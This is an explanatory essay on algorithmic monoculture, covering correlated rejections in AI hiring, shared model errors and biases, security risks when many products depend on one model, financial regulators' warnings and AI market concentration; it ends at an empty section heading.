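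3. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.
4. The algorithm is more accurate than either human.
5. The firms hire in random order. Each takes the highest candidate still available on its list, and candidates always accept.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability falls by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. With a factor of 2 for humans and 2.15 for the algorithm, a human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.5% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

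| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | $124,100 | $123,000 |
| The algorithm | $127,200 | $123,300 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but if both use it they get $123,300 each, less than the $124,100 each would get if both kept their human evaluators.

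In Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof, the loss follows from two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because more good candidates are left.

Suppose the algorithm is only as accurate as a human evaluator. If one firm uses it, the other should use its own evaluator, because an independent opinion is worth more than the algorithm's second choice. As the algorithm improves, its extra accuracy eventually makes up exactly for the lack of an independent opinion, and the other firm has no preference between the two. That firm then gains nothing by switching to the algorithm, but its rival's switch still hurts it, because a more accurate rival leaves weaker candidates behind. Both firms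 would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm strictly prefers to use it, and both still end up worse off than if neither did.

The loss disappears if the algorithm is much better than the humans. In the example, that happens once it identifies the best candidate about 60.5% of the time, so firms end up worse off only within a narrow range of accuracy. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under another standard model, Plackett-Luce, a fresh ranking has no advantage over a shared one of equal accuracy, and firms should always use the most accurate ranking available. With some other patterns of error, a firm can do better by sharing its competitor's ranking.

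Known losses are mostly small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, with three candidates, the total value of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, it falls by about 0.2%. They left open how large the loss could be in general, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) answers that it is "not that bad". Hedden and Raghavan put the limit at a factor of two, meaning that firms free to choose their methods always achieve at least half of the best possible total, and usually much more. (Manish Raghavan is a co-author of both the original result and the later defence of monoculture.)

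### Rejection by one vendor's models

The best evidence on how often real applicants are rejected everywhere they apply comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

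Applicants for these jobs played online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees apart from random people in its database. Pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days, so several models often judged the same results. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because employers received an average of 2,404 applications per position and were unlikely to consider those the models did not recommend.

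Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all four. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected by all ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, those figures would have been about 3% and less than 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions rejected far more people than others. But Bommasani and colleagues also used each position's own rejection rate, and still found that more people were rejected by every position they applied to than chance would explain.

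They then looked for the same pattern in an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. In that data, the share of applicants who heard back from none of the companies was close to the chance rate. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralized screening.

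The comparison is less convincing because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive to employers, while real applicants differ in ability. A weak candidate might be rejected by ten employers even if all ten judged independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability, so they could not tell how many of the rejections were mistakes. The repeated rejections still count as outcome homogenization, which covers deserved rejections as well as mistaken ones, but they are much less worrying if most were deserved.

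To see whether rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere, the researchers ran the game results of 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models. Even the least successful applicant passed 52 of them. The researchers also simulated people applying to a realistic range of positions. These applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

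### Discrimination that averages conceal

A vendor's model can also spread ordinary bias to many employers. US regulators use the "four-fifths rule" to decide when a hiring procedure needs scrutiny. A procedure fails if it selects one group at less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

Taken together, the pymetrics models passed the test, recommending 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But opposite biases can cancel out in an average. If one job accepts 60% of White and 40% of Black applicants and another does the reverse, both fail the test, though the combined rates are equal. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. About 11% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and these received 26% of the applications from Black applicants. About 5% failed for Asian applicants, and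 these received 15% of the applications from Asian applicants.

The result is notable because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model, and its games did not openly reveal anyone's race. It does not prove illegal discrimination, since an employer may be able to justify a test that affects groups differently. Bommasani and colleagues think they underestimated the problem because most applicants did not state their race.

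Prejudice among human recruiters varies widely between employers. According to Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 paper, Kline and colleagues found that 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who meets a prejudiced employer may therefore find a fairer one, but a bias common to most hiring software would be harder to escape.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for such common biases. They gave ten language models from different developers vacancies in 76 occupations, with two fictitious candidates for each vacancy. They varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a particular race, sex and age. They also tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant.

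A candidate counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the other person. The exclusion rate rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Among the post-trained models, it was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. The models tended to favour Black and female candidates, so the shared bias was mainly against older people. Post-training made that bias worse in eight of the ten models.

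Most of the overall rise has a harmless explanation. After post-training, the models' choices depended more on how well each candidate's skills and experience matched the job, and ten good judges should agree when one candidate is clearly weaker. "Exclusion" here means losing to one rival for one vacancy, which is much less serious than failing to find work anywhere. The gap between older and younger candidates is harder to explain this way, because the researchers changed the signs of age but kept the qualifications the same. However, no real employer made these decisions.

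### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If models from different companies made different mistakes, employers could avoid monoculture by buying from different vendors. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues tested whether commercial systems do make different mistakes. They compared three systems each for image recognition, speech recognition and text analysis, using eleven datasets. The study used test data and did not follow decisions about real people.

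Shared failures appeared in several settings, and Toups and colleagues found that improving the models did little to reduce them. Some shared failures happen because the case is hard. In a separate analysis of skin images, the models tended to fail on the same images that dermatologists got wrong, but this explained only part of the pattern. The models' shared failures also differed by race in a way that the dermatologists' failures did not.

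Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
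| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer almost every time, though neither company had announced a connection.

Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even two students who had never met would often choose the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people instead. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean perfectly matching errors. Typical figures for human forecasters are between 0.1 and 0.3, but these come from earlier research on other questions, so the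 size of the gap is uncertain.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. If they had all used the same model and job description, it would have been 75%. Choosing among different models prevented most, but not all, of the exclusion that a single model would cause. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

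Shared training data is one likely cause of shared errors. In 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues trained some sets of models on the same examples and others on different examples from the same source. Sharing examples generally increased homogenization, the tendency of models to fail the same people or groups, without changing the error rates. With census data, homogenization was much greater for individuals than for racial groups, so a study that only compared groups would have missed most of it. Building systems on a shared foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In one image-recognition test, systems built from scratch failed on the same cases more often than systems with a shared foundation.

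These experiments included a small test related to lending, on a standard dataset of 1,000 German credit contracts. The test shows how models behave on old records, but not whether several banks refuse the same person, so the case for homogenization in lending rests mainly on the analogy with hiring.

### When arbitrary rejection wrongs someone

Suppose a shop refuses to hire anyone whose surname begins with K. The rule is arbitrary, but the people it excludes can apply elsewhere. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that an isolated arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it misjudges. They think arbitrariness becomes a moral problem when the same algorithm, or several trained on the same data, make decisions in many places, because an arbitrary rule can then exclude someone from a wide range of opportunities.

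Creel and Hellman argue that the harm does not depend on whether the rejected people belong to a disadvantaged group. People whose names begin with K have no history of oppression, but they would have a serious complaint if nobody would employ them. The argument applies only to arbitrary exclusion. A hospital group and a private clinic do nothing wrong if they both refuse to employ a surgeon who has failed the licensing exam.

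In a later manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel argues that excluded people could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people. Creel suggests firms add some randomness to their screening, so that human recruiters at different firms read different people's applications.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that having a person read an application makes little difference to an applicant who still doesn't get the job. They also argue that applicants who fail the screening did have a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance to win the championship when the season began. The comparison works if applicants can improve their results by preparing better, but less well for someone like Behm, if the algorithm penalized him for a condition he could not change.

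### Whether monoculture leaves more people out

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, argues that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. In their model, the number of jobs is fixed, so the number of people without one is too.

Suppose the 1,000 applicants in the three-employer example are competing for 700 jobs. With a shared model, 700 people pass at every firm and choose among three offers, while 300 get none. If the models were independent and the standards stayed the same, 973 people would receive at least one offer, far more than the number of jobs. The firms would have to raise their standards until each rejected about 67% of applicants, so that roughly 30% (0.67³) were rejected by all three. There would still be 300 people without a job, though they would be different people.

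Peng and Garg also find that monoculture benefits some applicants. Anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm, and so can take the job they most want. Employers do worse, because many independent judgements would together identify the best people. Kim and colleagues' simulations supported the prediction for applicants. In the simulations, making 30 applications instead of one increased a person's chance of a job about sevenfold when firms ranked people randomly, but only about twofold when all firms used the same language model. Monoculture therefore reduces the advantage of people with the time and money to apply everywhere, but it also makes persistence less useful to someone the model has misjudged.

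Hedden and Raghavan add that monoculture is not necessarily worse for disadvantaged groups. A single biased algorithm could exclude a whole group, but many separate algorithms can also leave all its members without work, even if no algorithm ranks the group last. A single algorithm may also be easier to inspect and correct.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a shared algorithm may fail to learn. If it underrates someone and every firm follows its advice, nobody discovers how well that person would have done. In their simulations, separate algorithms produced better information about which candidates were best. Firms could in principle avoid the problem by combining all their information into one algorithm, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt this would be practical.

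This defence depends on the number of jobs being fixed. That is a reasonable approximation for a whole labour market, but it only determines how many people go without work, not whether the same people are unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance, but that is little help to someone who can't get the first job they would need to prove themselves.

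The assumption also fits some decisions better than others. Hedden and Raghavan think lending resembles hiring, because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. But a bank that wrongly refuses a small business might buy government bonds with the money, in which case no other business benefits. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. If several hospitals' systems all miss the same patient's cancer, no other patient benefits.

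### Human prejudice as the comparison

Recruiters share prejudices too. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that recruiters overrate physically attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. If such prejudices are common, some people will be rejected almost everywhere even without algorithms, and the 2.7% baseline in the three-employer example is too low. The realistic figure for human employers is between 2.7% and 30%, depending on how similar their prejudices are.

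The available comparisons suggest that people's errors are less alike than AI models' errors. Human forecasters differed from one another more than the three language models did, and racial bias varies widely between employers. But people and models did not judge the same real applicants in either comparison. A shared model could also be an improvement where most employers hold the same strong prejudice, provided it did not learn that prejudice from their past decisions.

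### How severe the harm could be

Long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes employers less likely to offer an interview. The pymetrics records do not show how often screening algorithms cause long unemployment, because they end with the models' recommendations, leave out who eventually found a job, and mostly cover people who applied to only one pymetrics position.

The evidence so far supports treating monoculture as a real risk to a minority of applicants, but its effect on overall unemployment is unknown. No study has shown that it has created a permanently excluded class of workers. The evidence for discrimination is somewhat stronger. About 155,000 applications from Black and Asian applicants went to positions that failed the four-fifths test for their group, and that test does not require proof that rejected applicants were qualified.

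The harm could grow as more employers use AI. HireVue, another vendor, served more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies in May 2023. If a few companies come to supply most models, employers will have fewer independent assessments to choose from. Even a competitive market might not solve this, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

Regulators would find it difficult to notice if twenty companies rejected the same person for the same mistaken reason. In the United States, large employers report the makeup of their workforce to the government every year, but the figures are anonymous totals that don't include rejected applicants. Nobody can use them to follow an applicant from one employer to the next.

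## Shared weaknesses in products built on the same model

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about monoculture more for security than for hiring. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they warn that if many products rely on one model, an attacker can exploit a flaw in that model across all of them. They use this to argue against nonproliferation policies, which include export controls on AI hardware, required licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run).

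Their argument has four steps:

1. Nonproliferation reduces the number of companies that can offer powerful models.
2. Product developers have fewer models to choose from, so more products depend on each one.
3. Products built on the same model inherit its flaws.
4. Anyone who discovers such a flaw can use it against all of those products.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments could not enforce nonproliferation, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and malicious actors would ignore licensing rules. The policy could still shrink the market, as the first step claims, if only law-abiding companies comply. Hospitals and banks would then choose from a few licensed models, while criminals could also use unlicensed ones.

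A simple example shows what changes when products share a model. Suppose there are 100 products, and each model has a 5% chance per year of an attack that disables every product built on it. The products could all use one model, or they could be divided equally among ten models that fail independently:

| | Ten models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of products disabled per year | 5 | 5 |
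| Chance that an attack disables any product in a year | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that attacks disable at least half of them in a year | 0.006% | 5% |

With ten models, attacks succeed more often, but each one does much less damage. This matters most when one product can replace another. If one bank's payment system fails, its customers may be able to pay through another bank, but only if that bank's system still works.

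### The Windows worms

Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent is the spread of worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The best-known statement of the problem is *CyberInsecurity* (2003), by Geer, Pfleeger and five other security experts. At the time, Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating-system software sold in the United States. Geer and colleagues argued that two worms, Nimda and Slammer, spread so quickly because nearly all the computers they reached had the same vulnerabilities.

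Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare generator protects a hospital if the first one breaks down by chance, but a spare computer with the same flaw as the first doesn't help against a worm that can reach both. They compared diversity to a farmer growing more than one crop, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

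The case is imperfect evidence for the essay's argument. Slammer spread partly because many users had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released six months earlier. Geer and colleagues also blamed the complexity of Microsoft's code, which would have caused security problems even if Microsoft had had a smaller market share. Their publisher, a computer industry association, had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly, although it said they reached their conclusions independently.

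Nonproliferation did not create the Windows monoculture either. Geer and colleagues attributed it to lock-in, since customers could not easily switch when their programs and files depended on Windows. AI could likewise become a monoculture without licensing rules, because leading models are expensive to train and customers may find it hard to change suppliers. The worms therefore support the third and fourth steps of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument better than the first.

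### The CrowdStrike failure

A shared product can also fail without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its software on customers' Windows computers. The software expected 20 pieces of input and received 21, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It tried to read memory beyond the permitted range, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, as Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reported, but by then it had reached computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, according to The Stack. Communications of the ACM reported that hospitals cancelled surgeries, airlines grounded planes and emergency call centres had outages lasting several hours. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says it took until July 29 to bring about 99%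 of the company's Windows sensors back online.

Computers stayed vulnerable to the Slammer worm because their owners were slow to install a fix. Automatic updates are a good remedy for that, but they also let CrowdStrike's mistake reach millions of computers before anyone could stop it. Similarly, an AI company that serves its model over the internet can correct a flaw for all its customers at once, but it can also introduce one.

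The CrowdStrike failure came from how one program handled its input, and that program was not a language model. It shows how widely a supplier's error can spread, but it is not evidence of how often AI suppliers will make such errors.

### Whether a flaw carries across AI products

Two products built on the same model can have different weaknesses. One might let the model send emails and move money, while the other only lets it summarize documents. Developers can also add their own filters and limits. A flaw in the model exposes both products, but an attacker may be able to do serious damage through only one of them.

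Narayanan and Kapoor rely on this kind of protection elsewhere in the essay. They call attempts to train models to refuse misuse "extremely brittle", because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a criminal. They would put the main defences outside the model, in places such as email filters and web browsers. If those defences work, a shared flaw does less damage than the comparison with Windows suggests. But if companies rely on the model's training instead, one way of getting around it could work in many products.

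It is less clear whether different models also share flaws. Kim and colleagues found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, even when they come from different companies, which suggests that buying from several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025), participants in a workshop of the UK's AI Consortium, which brings together public and private organizations, thought that similar models from different vendors could produce correlated errors and spread flaws quickly between institutions.

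This was the participants' judgement, not a measurement. Kim and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes on multiple-choice questions, which differ from flaws that an attacker can exploit. Two models might both get the same date wrong, but an attack that makes one reveal a customer's records might fail on the other. The figures for ten models in the 100-product example hold only if the models fail independently. If there were a 2% chance each year of an attack that worked on all ten, the yearly chance of losing every product would be at least 2%, however many suppliers there were.

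### Warnings from financial regulators

Financial regulators have considered shared models in more detail than most, because banks can fail together even when each one manages its own risks well. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes several ways this could happen:

- **Lending:** many banks rely on a model with the same hidden error, underestimate the same risks and lend too much to the same kinds of borrower. When the loans go bad, all of them cut back on lending.
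- **Trading:** funds using similar models buy the same assets and then sell them at the same time.
- **Outages:** a widely used model stops working, and many firms cannot make urgent payments.
- **Cyberattacks:** attackers exploit a weakness that many important firms share.

The Bank compares the lending scenario to the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions mispriced the same risks without modern AI. It uses the CrowdStrike failure as an example of an outage.

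The trading scenario can occur even if the model has no flaw. Suppose ten funds have borrowed money to buy the same bonds. When the price drops, the model might sensibly advise each fund to sell, because selling would protect a fund that acted alone. If all ten sell, the price falls further and other funds that borrowed money have to sell as well, which makes the losses worse for everyone.

So far these are mostly warnings about the future. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found that financial firms apparently made limited use of generative AI for critical functions. The Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found that few collected data on whether AI was causing firms to trade alike. The Bank of England's *Record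 of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) notes "little evidence" that firms had adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. Firms held back partly because advanced AI was hard to interpret and predict. The committee expected the risk to grow, perhaps rapidly.

Concern about suppliers has increased since then. In August 2026, the Financial Stability Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned finance ministers in a letter that the most advanced AI could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks. He wrote that this could undermine confidence in markets, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers" (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). In November, the European Central Bank published research finding that firms can share risks even when they use AI for different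 tasks (reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026). For example, one bank's fraud detection and another's credit scoring could depend on the same cloud company.

A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, found third-party AI in 53% of "high-materiality" systems at UK financial firms, meaning those that matter most to a firm (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). However, "third-party" means only that the AI came from outside the firm, so the figure would be the same if every firm used a different supplier.

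Regulators have warned about these risks but have been slower to act. A UK law lets them supervise companies that the financial system depends on, but Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained in April 2026 that its powers were "sitting unused". The government expected to choose the first companies for supervision that year, according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Bank of England denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was testing how AI agents might cause herding in markets, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

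### Whether a few strong suppliers are safer

A large supplier can afford better security than a small one. The Financial Stability Board notes that well-resourced outside providers can make banks more resilient, and that a bank with too many suppliers may struggle to manage them all. Geer and colleagues acknowledged that Microsoft, as a monopoly, could delay a product to improve its security without fear of losing customers to a rival.

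In the 100-product example, suppose a single well-defended model has only a 1% yearly risk of a successful attack, compared with 5% for each of the ten weaker models. The average number of products disabled falls from five a year to one, but there is now a 1% chance of losing all 100 at once. If harm is proportional to the number of products disabled, the single model is clearly better. But large failures may be disproportionately harmful, because nothing is left to take over. If harm grows with the square of the number disabled, the expected harm per year is

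one model: p × 100² = 10,000p

ten models: 10² × (0.475 + 0.25) = 72.5

where p is the single model's yearly risk. (The figures in brackets are the variance of the number of models that fail and the square of its average.) At a risk of 1%, the single model's expected harm is 100, so the ten weaker models are safer. It would need a risk below 0.725%, about a seventh of theirs, to be the better choice.

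Nobody knows whether a dominant AI company would be seven times as secure as its smaller rivals, or whether harm grows in this way. A dominant model is also a more valuable target, so attackers have reason to spend more effort on it. Geer (2003) noted in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* that farmers need ever more energy and fertilizer to keep a monoculture going. Keeping a widely used model secure may similarly require more and more investment.

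A single supplier can also make its copies less alike. In 2006, Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code, so that an attack on one computer would be less likely to work on another. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reported that Geer felt vindicated but thought the risks of the monoculture remained the same. An AI company could try to vary its models for different customers, but models that seem different to customers may still share the weakness that an attacker uses.

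### Open-weight models as a monoculture

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend open model releases to promote competition. Such releases let a bank run a model on its own computers, so it can keep using the model if the developer has an outage or goes out of business. But if thousands of companies download the same model, their products will all be exposed to its flaws. The Bank of England warns that an error in widely used open-source components could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

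Open-weight models may also be harder to repair. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each company has to install it, and some will not, as happened with the fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited. Companies that have modified their copies may have to redo and retest their changes. But a faulty update would probably spread more slowly than CrowdStrike's did, because each company decides when to install it.

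Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that open models let many more people look for flaws. They argue that under nonproliferation, only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access to leading models that safety research needs. They could add that if too many products rely on one open model, the remedy is more open models, and that companies should have defences that work even if a model has flaws. As an example from finance, they might cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading probably contributed to. Regulators responded with measures such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast, regardless of what software traders use.

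This reply is persuasive about outages and bad trades, but less so about deliberate attacks. The essay's case against restricting powerful AI in cybersecurity depended on AI continuing to favour defenders, and Kapoor and Narayanan have since accepted that better agents might give attackers the advantage. If that happened, making powerful models widely available would reduce dependence on any one supplier but also help more attackers, and policymakers would have to weigh the two risks. The essay allows for this by advising them to promote open models cautiously and be ready to change course.

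"AI as Normal Technology" generally favors competition but doesn't specify how many models would be enough. Geer and colleagues' 50% limit would be hard to apply to AI, because a bank may buy software from a company that rents its model from a second company and its computers from a third. In a 2024 survey cited by the Bank of England, about half of the UK financial firms surveyed said they only partly understood the AI they used.

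## Entrenched corporate power

Narayanan and Kapoor include "concentration of power" in their list of systemic harms but do not explain how AI would cause it. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay mostly treats it as a result of nonproliferation policies. The argument that AI favours a few companies even without such policies comes mainly from critics of the technology industry.

The argument combines claims about market concentration, political influence and entrenchment. A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. A firm has political influence when it can change what governments do. Power is entrenched when it is hard to remove through competition, elections or law.

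Market concentration, political influence and entrenchment can each exist without the others. A town with two bakeries has a highly concentrated bread market, but the bakers may have no influence over the mayor, and anyone can open a third bakery. Thousands of small farms can influence a government through their association, although none has a noticeable share of the market. Taxi owners are entrenched if the law limits the number of licences, even if each owns only one car.

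Influence can also disappear quickly. After Democrats won the November 2026 elections, investors marked down Elon Musk's SpaceXAI because of his relationship with the Trump administration, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. If four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is

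40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The index reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Squaring the market shares gives large firms more weight, so a firm with 40% contributes 16 times as much as a firm with 10%.

US regulators use the index to assess mergers. Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Regulators presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800, though the companies can try to prove otherwise. A merger of firms with shares a and b adds 2ab to the index, so if the two smallest firms in the example merged, it would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400. Between 2010 and 2023 the threshold was 2,500 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), which the example also exceeds.

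Even a market divided equally among five firms scores 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and counts as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score, which makes markets easier to compare.

The best recent figures for AI models come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on what businesses spend on AI. It covers spending through APIs, the connections that let a company's own software use a model. Anthropic's share of this spending rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. For open-weight models, 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese news article about Menlo's findings, gives the Chinese model Kimi 61% of American companies' spending, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11%, Meta's Llama 7% and Qwen 3%. For cloud services, which rent out computing power,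 Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports shares of 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google. The resulting scores are:

| Market | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| The four-firm example | 3,000 | 3.3 |
| Business spending on models through APIs, 2025 | about 2,800 | 3.6 |
| Business spending on models through APIs, 2026 | about 4,080 | 2.5 |
| US business spending on open-weight models, 2026 | about 4,130 | 2.4 |
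| Cloud services worldwide, third quarter of 2026 | about 1,360 | 7.4 |

By this measure, the concentration of spending on AI models is far above the American threshold and rose sharply in a year. The cloud market is below the threshold, though a merger between Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses would push it above.

However, Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its report relies on a survey of about 400 American decision makers. The result also depends on what counts as the market. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building AI agents. OpenAI came first with 33%, followed by Google with 24% and Anthropic with only 11%. Those three shares contribute about 1,800 points to the index, less than half the score for API spending.

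Share of spending also differs from share of use. Open-weight models receive only 4% of what American companies spend on models but process 19% of the text. A high score also means less for open-weight models, because the developer cannot easily raise the price or cut off a customer who already has a copy.

### The fixed cost of training

A company has to pay for developing a model before it sells anything, and the cost is the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million. The average cost of serving a customer is

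average cost = F / q + c

where F is the cost of development, q the number of customers and c the cost of running the model for one of them. Suppose development costs $10 billion and running the model costs $100 per customer. A company with 100 million customers has an average cost of $200, while a rival with 10 million has an average cost of $1,100. The smaller company cannot match the larger one's price without losing money.

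Fixed costs also limit how many companies a market can support, and a growing market does not necessarily have room for more if those costs grow too. Suppose customers spend $60 billion a year on leading models, and half of that pays for running them. The remaining $30 billion can support three companies that each spend $10 billion a year on development. If the market doubled, it could support six companies, but still only three if competition for the best model also doubled each company's development costs.

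Menlo estimates that the industry spends $102.5 billion a year on developing models and that businesses spend $176.8 billion a year on using AI. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, 2026, the largest on record, and that its first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. The shares it sold were worth about four-fifths of Menlo's estimate of the industry's annual development spending. A new competitor would have to persuade investors to take a similar risk on a company with fewer customers.

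Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize the opposite trend, arguing that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making it easier to enter the market. Both trends can be real, since the cost of matching last year's best model may fall quickly while the cost of building this year's rises. In that case, the leaders' power depends on how many customers need the best model. Kharazian analysed payments by American businesses that use the finance company Ramp, and found that the leading models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October 2026, slightly more than in September.

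### Chips and cloud services

Companies that develop models depend on others for chips and data centres. A supplier with few rivals can charge them high prices and profit whichever developer succeeds. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. OpenAI, a model developer, had revenue of about $10 billion in the third quarter and made very large losses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

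Nvidia's profits are a sign of market power, but they don't show how long that power will last. A company can earn unusually high profits during a shortage and lose them when competitors expand production. Google already designs its own AI chips.

The cloud companies both supply AI developers and own part of them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, notes in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that Microsoft backs OpenAI, while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. If a customer leaves Google's model for Anthropic's, Google loses a sale but may recover part of the loss through its stake in Anthropic. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index treats Google and Anthropic as unrelated, so it can make an industry with many such links look more competitive than it is.

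### Data from users

A popular product may also improve faster. The company learns from users what works and what fails, and uses this information to train a better model, which attracts more users. According to AI Now, Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant by accumulating so much data, computing infrastructure and money that they could outcompete or buy their rivals.

Recent results do not show that this process is decisive for AI models. Google and Meta have some of the largest collections of user data, but Google lost more than half of its share of API spending in a year, and Meta's Llama has a small share of the open-weight market. Organizations are also often reluctant to give AI companies sensitive data, and regulations may forbid it, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. User data may matter more for consumer products than for those sold to businesses.

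### The cost of switching

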